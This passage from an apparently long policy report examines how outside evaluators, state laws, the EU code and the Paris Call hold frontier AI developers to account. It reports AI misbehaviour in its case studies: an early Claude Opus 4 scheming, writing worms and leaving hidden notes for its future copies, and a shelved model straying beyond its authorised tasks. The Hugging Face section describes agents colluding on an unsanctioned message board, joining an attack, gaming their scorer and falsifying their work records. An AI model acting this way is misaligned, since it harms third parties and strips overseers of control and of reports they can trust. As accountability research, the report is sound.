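OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with this law, commits the company to considering outsiders' feedback only "where appropriate". This wording probably complies, because California requires companies to describe their approach, not to do a minimum amount of outside testing.

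### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought its duties were broad and not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

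New York's rules on outside assessors are nearly the same as California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the use of third parties to assess risks among the subjects that a framework must cover. At release, the developer must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act. It could therefore specify what "extent" means without a new law, for instance by requiring developers to name the testers and give dates.

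Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. The abandoned Californian draft would have required audits two years later. If auditors will not be ready until 2030, as the Californian committee feared, the first Illinois audits may be weak.

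The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final vote, requires the auditor to be competent, to employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and to have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

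The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. In the report, the auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses the audit's methods, the staff who carried it out and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

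This would fill much of the third column for the developers it covers. The auditor checks that the company complies with its own framework, among its other duties, and so has to ask whether the company carried out the tests it promised. Publication is compulsory, unlike in Anthropic's plan for a yearly procedural review. Readers would also get most of the information listed at the start of this section, though about the audit of the company rather than tests of a model.

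The audit does not assess the framework itself, so a company with lax thresholds could pass easily. The developer also chooses the auditor, who still has an interest in being rehired despite the ban on payment by results. The bill calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI safety. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. Illinois's auditors could apply those criteria, although an industry-backed body may write ones that its backers find easy to meet.

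Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer could satisfy parts of the law by following a federal standard, but only if that standard required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the bill's. Congress could still override the state law entirely.

### Outside evaluation under the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they have done so. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's rule that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

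The code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already found acceptable under the code's conditions. The second is when it searched early for evaluators but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Either way, the company must justify going without outside evaluators in its report to the European Commission's AI Office.

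The code has the "comply or explain" rule that the Seoul pledge lacked, because a company that uses no outside testers must show that it had an accepted reason. Its weakness is that the explanation goes to the regulator. The public may see only a summary, which the code requires only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. California's disclosures are less demanding, but the public can read them on the company's website. A regulator is better placed than the public to ask follow-up questions, but researchers and journalists cannot compare companies without seeing their reports.

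The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of these models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

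Companies can decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside evaluators.

The table compares the four sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, so all three laws cover much the same developers.

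| | In force | Main developers covered | Duty concerning outsiders | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 53** | January 2026 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; revenue above $500 million | Describe the use of third parties; disclose the extent of their involvement at release | $1 million per violation |
| **New York: RAISE Act** | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million for a first violation |
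| **Illinois: SB 315** | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| **EU: AI Act and code** | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Use outside evaluators or justify an exception | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

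None of these rules requires a company to consult civil society or the public, and the American states let developers choose who tests their models. The US government's pre-release review, in operation since June 2026, is separate from all of these rules.

### The Paris Call

Governments have also continued to seek voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on.

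Macron announced in a French-language post that everyone had committed to better "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models' risks. The developers' promise is much more guarded. According to the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with outside testers can therefore carry on as before, and one that has never used them can argue that continuing without them is consistent with its existing practices.

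A passage addressed to all the participants is firmer. It commits them to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". However, it applies only where national authorities have such standards, and it names no body to check whether companies comply. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

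Published lists of the signatories differ slightly. The Dutch government names nine companies and nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan. Stanciuc counted ten companies and six countries. Both lists include only five of the twenty Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

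All five had already signed the EU's code, which has stricter provisions on outside testing than the Paris Call. The most useful new promise may therefore be the one about publication. The participants agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test methods and results. If the format included the assessor's name, the version tested and the dates, readers could compare companies without piecing together details from system cards and press statements. The declaration does not specify what the format must contain or when the repository should open.

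## Whether outside involvement held companies to account

A shared repository of test results, like the one the Paris Call promises, would show readers what outsiders found but not whether any company acted on it. Learning that requires tracing individual findings and applying Bovens's four steps: whether the company explained itself, whether outsiders could question it, whether they judged its conduct, and whether it faced any consequences. Few cases are public in enough detail for this. Most involve Anthropic or OpenAI, which have let outsiders in most often. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because companies that admit no outsiders have no outside findings to trace.

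### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming. When deception would help the model reach its goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing that version or using it internally. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself.

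Anthropic released a later version of the model on 22 May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the system card, with its own response. Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed this partly to a fault that made early versions too likely to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely corrected. Anthropic was confident that the final model was not dramatically more deceptive than other leading models, although it expected some of the behaviour to persist at a lower rate. It based this judgement on its own testing, and the system card reports no second test by Apollo.

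Apollo gave a clear judgement and Anthropic explained itself publicly, which is more than most outside tests lead to. But the advice may not have changed anything. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about, but it already knew of the fault and would probably have corrected it anyway. A second test would have let Apollo check whether the correction had worked.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it act differently. California's law and the EU's duties for providers of these models were not yet in force. The decision rested with Anthropic's executives and board and, indirectly, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

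### Weaknesses that government testers found

OpenAI credits its testing partnerships with the US centre and AISI with "concrete improvements in our systems", including work on safeguards against biological misuse. In September 2025, the company reported that the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

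AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies.

These are the clearest cases of outsiders making a model safer. Neither institute could have ordered OpenAI to act, but OpenAI had good reasons to do so, because a flaw that exposes customers' accounts is bad for business and this one took a day to repair. The monitoring weakness that METR found at Anthropic was also quick to fix. Companies evidently listen when a finding is specific and the remedy is easy. Delaying a release by several months would be much harder for them to accept, and there is no public case of a company doing so because an outsider asked.

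### The report of shortened testing

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its own staff and outside groups to test the safety of its newest models from several months to a few days. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

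For comparison, Anderljung and colleagues record that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before its release. They recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny for leading models of that generation, and more as the risks grow. To warn against rushing, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers and certifiers hurried to keep up with a competitive delivery schedule.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also defended its use of checkpoints, saying they were basically identical to the models it released. Automation is a reasonable justification for faster testing when a computer can run and mark the tests, but a weaker one when testers are searching for unforeseen dangers, which the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests takes time.

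The criticism does not seem to have won outsiders more time before releases. Seven months later, METR had ten days to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in November 2026 AISI had four to test GPT-6.2 Astra. No outsider could insist on more. OpenAI could have extended the tests itself, but if one company alone waits six months, its rivals will release several models in that time. A government could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same minimum testing period of every company.

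### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

The tests in these reports were internal. It is unclear whether METR, Apollo or any other outsider contributed evidence or advice. If none did, OpenAI restrained itself, which is welcome but not accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum was involved. If any did, their part is exactly what companies agreed to describe under Commitment VIII.

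The decision was a far greater sacrifice than repairing a flaw in a day. It was the largest known sacrifice in these cases, and it came from a process in which outsiders had no known role. This is some evidence against the view that outside scrutiny is what keeps companies careful. It does not show that internal checks are enough, because outsiders learn when a company's own tests stop a release but may never learn when those tests should have stopped one and did not.

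### The dismissals of October 2026

Outside assessors rely on employees to explain a company's records and tell them where to look, so a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is relevant here. The company fired safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

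OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it did not disclose the specific reasons for them.

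The researchers tell it differently in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They believe that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He responded that "talking to METR was my job".
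- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept managers informed. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

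The main factual disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", whereas Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak might have given METR something that a policy prohibited while believing that his role allowed it. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. The three cases may also have different explanations, since the reason Wang gives for her dismissal has nothing to do with METR.

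The bodies that received the letter could have pressed OpenAI for a fuller explanation, but they are part of the company's own governance. METR had no say over who served as its contact or whether that person kept the job.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end the work, and named METR as one of its embedded assessors on 16 November, although the access was narrower than Sam Altman had promised. Any effect on the remaining staff is harder to detect. Employees who think a frank conversation with an assessor could get them fired will probably say less, and the assessor may never know what it missed. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would help whichever account of the dismissals is right.

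### The case that this was accountability

Outsiders found flaws that the companies had missed, and the companies fixed at least some of them. Unfavourable results also reached the public. METR published its view that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not support its own conclusion, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice against an early version of Claude Opus 4. After METR's criticism, Anthropic gave it much deeper access to study a closely related subject, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than endorsements.

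Reputation can partly substitute for a formal penalty. AI companies need customers, political goodwill and scarce researchers, many of whom care about safety. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Such employees read what METR and Apollo publish, and their departure would hurt a company.

There is also a practical argument that modest accountability is worth more than a strict form that companies refuse. Companies let outsiders in voluntarily, and might have shown them much less if those outsiders had the power to punish them.

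### The case that it was consultation

One argument that outside involvement did not hold companies to account is that the companies had too much control over it. The company usually picks the assessor, decides what it may see and when, and faces no set consequence for ignoring the result. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The White House also influenced the timing in September 2026, when it had American companies keep new models from AISI. Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access can in effect veto any scrutiny. A company that can decline a test can avoid any unwelcome finding the test would have produced.

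Judging a company also requires a standard, and the safety frameworks seldom provide a precise one. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks' commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it had met them. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so the standard could fall for all of them at once. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for improving a company's own risk management than as a means of external accountability.

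Most testing before a release is consultation under Bovens's definition, however expert the outsider, because the outsider supplies evidence and the company decides. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was consultation when Apollo gave it, but it came closer to accountability when Anthropic published it, because readers could then ask why the final version deserved more trust. Embedded assessments that examine past conduct and end in a public report go further toward accountability.

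Overall, outside involvement is better described as consultation, with some weak accountability where assessors can publish. Publicity matters most to companies that present themselves as careful, such as Anthropic, and least to companies that have made no such claim. It also depends on the company having agreed to give outsiders access. The practical argument for voluntary access is sound within its limits and explains why outsiders accept weak terms, but those terms remain weak.

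### Secrecy, security and scarce expertise

Companies have three serious replies to the complaint that they keep too much control. Outsiders could reveal trade secrets, each extra copy of a model or way into a company's systems could help a thief, and few people are qualified to do the work.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, since helping every developer move faster could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But withholding this information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and a reader cannot tell how much each reason influenced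 the redactions.

METR's terms let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures keep readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot assess it for themselves without access.

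Brundage and colleagues respond to concerns about secrecy by pointing out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, and having AI systems summarise whatever is too sensitive to share. Using AI summaries needs caution, given how unreliable METR and Redwood found their AI analysts.

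Security is a better reason for limiting access, because a company cannot undo the theft of a model. Anderljung and colleagues accept this concern and recommend controlled access through the developer's own systems instead of handing models over. That reduces the risk of theft but leaves the developer in control of outsiders' access.

The shortage of experts affects assessors' independence as well as their capacity, because the same people move between companies and their assessors. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and Wang led a team at AISI before they joined OpenAI. Such people understand what assessors need, but an assessor who may want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A company's money can also threaten an assessor's independence. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four embedded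 assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which speaks well of it, but few auditors receive such an offer from a client. Brundage and colleagues propose consortia in which small organisations would pool their expertise, to make the most of the experts available.

The three replies justify limiting who sees what, but they don't justify letting a company ignore a finding without comment. A public response to each recommendation would reveal few secrets, put no model at risk and need no additional experts.

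### The ASPIRE criteria

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed six requirements for effective external scrutiny, which they called ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. As a warning, they cited the energy company Enron, whose outside auditors failed to report continuing fraud, partly because they lacked independence from its management. The table applies the six requirements to the outside scrutiny of leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026.

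| Requirement | What it demands | How far companies met it |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Models, background information and the ability to retrain a model | Partly: deep in some on-site assessments, but most tests used a remote connection |
| **Searching attitude** | Freedom and incentive to look for unknown problems, with protection from retaliation | Partly: strong among specialist assessors, but independent researchers can still lose their accounts |
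| **Proportionality** | More scrutiny for more dangerous models | Poorly: releases mostly set the timetable, and companies judge the danger |
| **Independence** | The developer gives up some control over selection, pay, scope, access and results | Poorly: METR refuses payment, but companies keep most of the other controls |
| **Resources** | Enough time, money and computing | Unevenly: generous computing in some cases, but often only days before a release |
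| **Expertise** | Deep knowledge of several fields | Mostly, for the risks that assessors covered, but with too few people |

Access improved most. In 2023, METR could not publish what it learned from its tests, and by late 2026 its staff were working inside Anthropic. Searching attitude is the hardest requirement to judge from outside. Anderljung and colleagues compare good scrutineers to scientists trying to discover something, because a fixed list of tests can miss new dangers and a developer can prepare for it. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars to meet emissions limits only during official tests. One of OpenAI's new agreements with METR partly allows this kind of open-ended scrutiny. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities and adapt its experiments as it learns, but only within the single training run the agreement covers.

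The Hugging Face break-in showed the problem with proportionality. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Scrutiny that starts when a product is nearly ready would have missed the most dangerous model involved.

Of the six ASPIRE requirements, independence matters most for accountability, and it is where companies have conceded least. But a company could disregard the work of even an assessor that met all six, because ASPIRE describes what makes scrutiny effective and does not separately require developers to respond. Anderljung and colleagues write that the results should inform decisions on whether to train, release or recall a model, but someone still has to make sure that they do.

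### The Hugging Face investigation, step by step

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best case to test in full, because the investigators documented their terms thoroughly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

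Many of the agents had received hacking tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They looked for a general way to fool the program that would score them, and wrongly believed that it would read the records of their work to check for cheating. They therefore also researched how to falsify those records, and sometimes succeeded. Bovens's four steps give these results:

1. Explanation: mostly met. OpenAI published its own account of the incident and gave the investigators unredacted transcripts. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It did all this by choice, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

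2. Questioning: partly met. When the investigators questioned gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more. However, the agreed scope consisted of seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and the remedies it planned. The investigators could press for better answers to the agreed questions but could not decide to ask different ones.

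3. Judgement: met for the agents, but not for the company. The report is frank about what the agents did and why. It does not assess whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or followed its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and it reports that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to them beyond what the text notes.

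4. Consequences: weakly met. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported at the end of August that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. The investigators' part in this is uncertain. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, eight days before their report came out, but it had already received two private versions. OpenAI says that their work informed its own analysis. The break-in itself would have put the company under heavy pressure in any case, and nobody could have required it to act on the report.

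OpenAI could have raised the last two scores without revealing more about its models. If the scope had included OpenAI's planned remedies, the investigators could have judged whether the remedies were adequate and reported some months later whether the company had carried them out.
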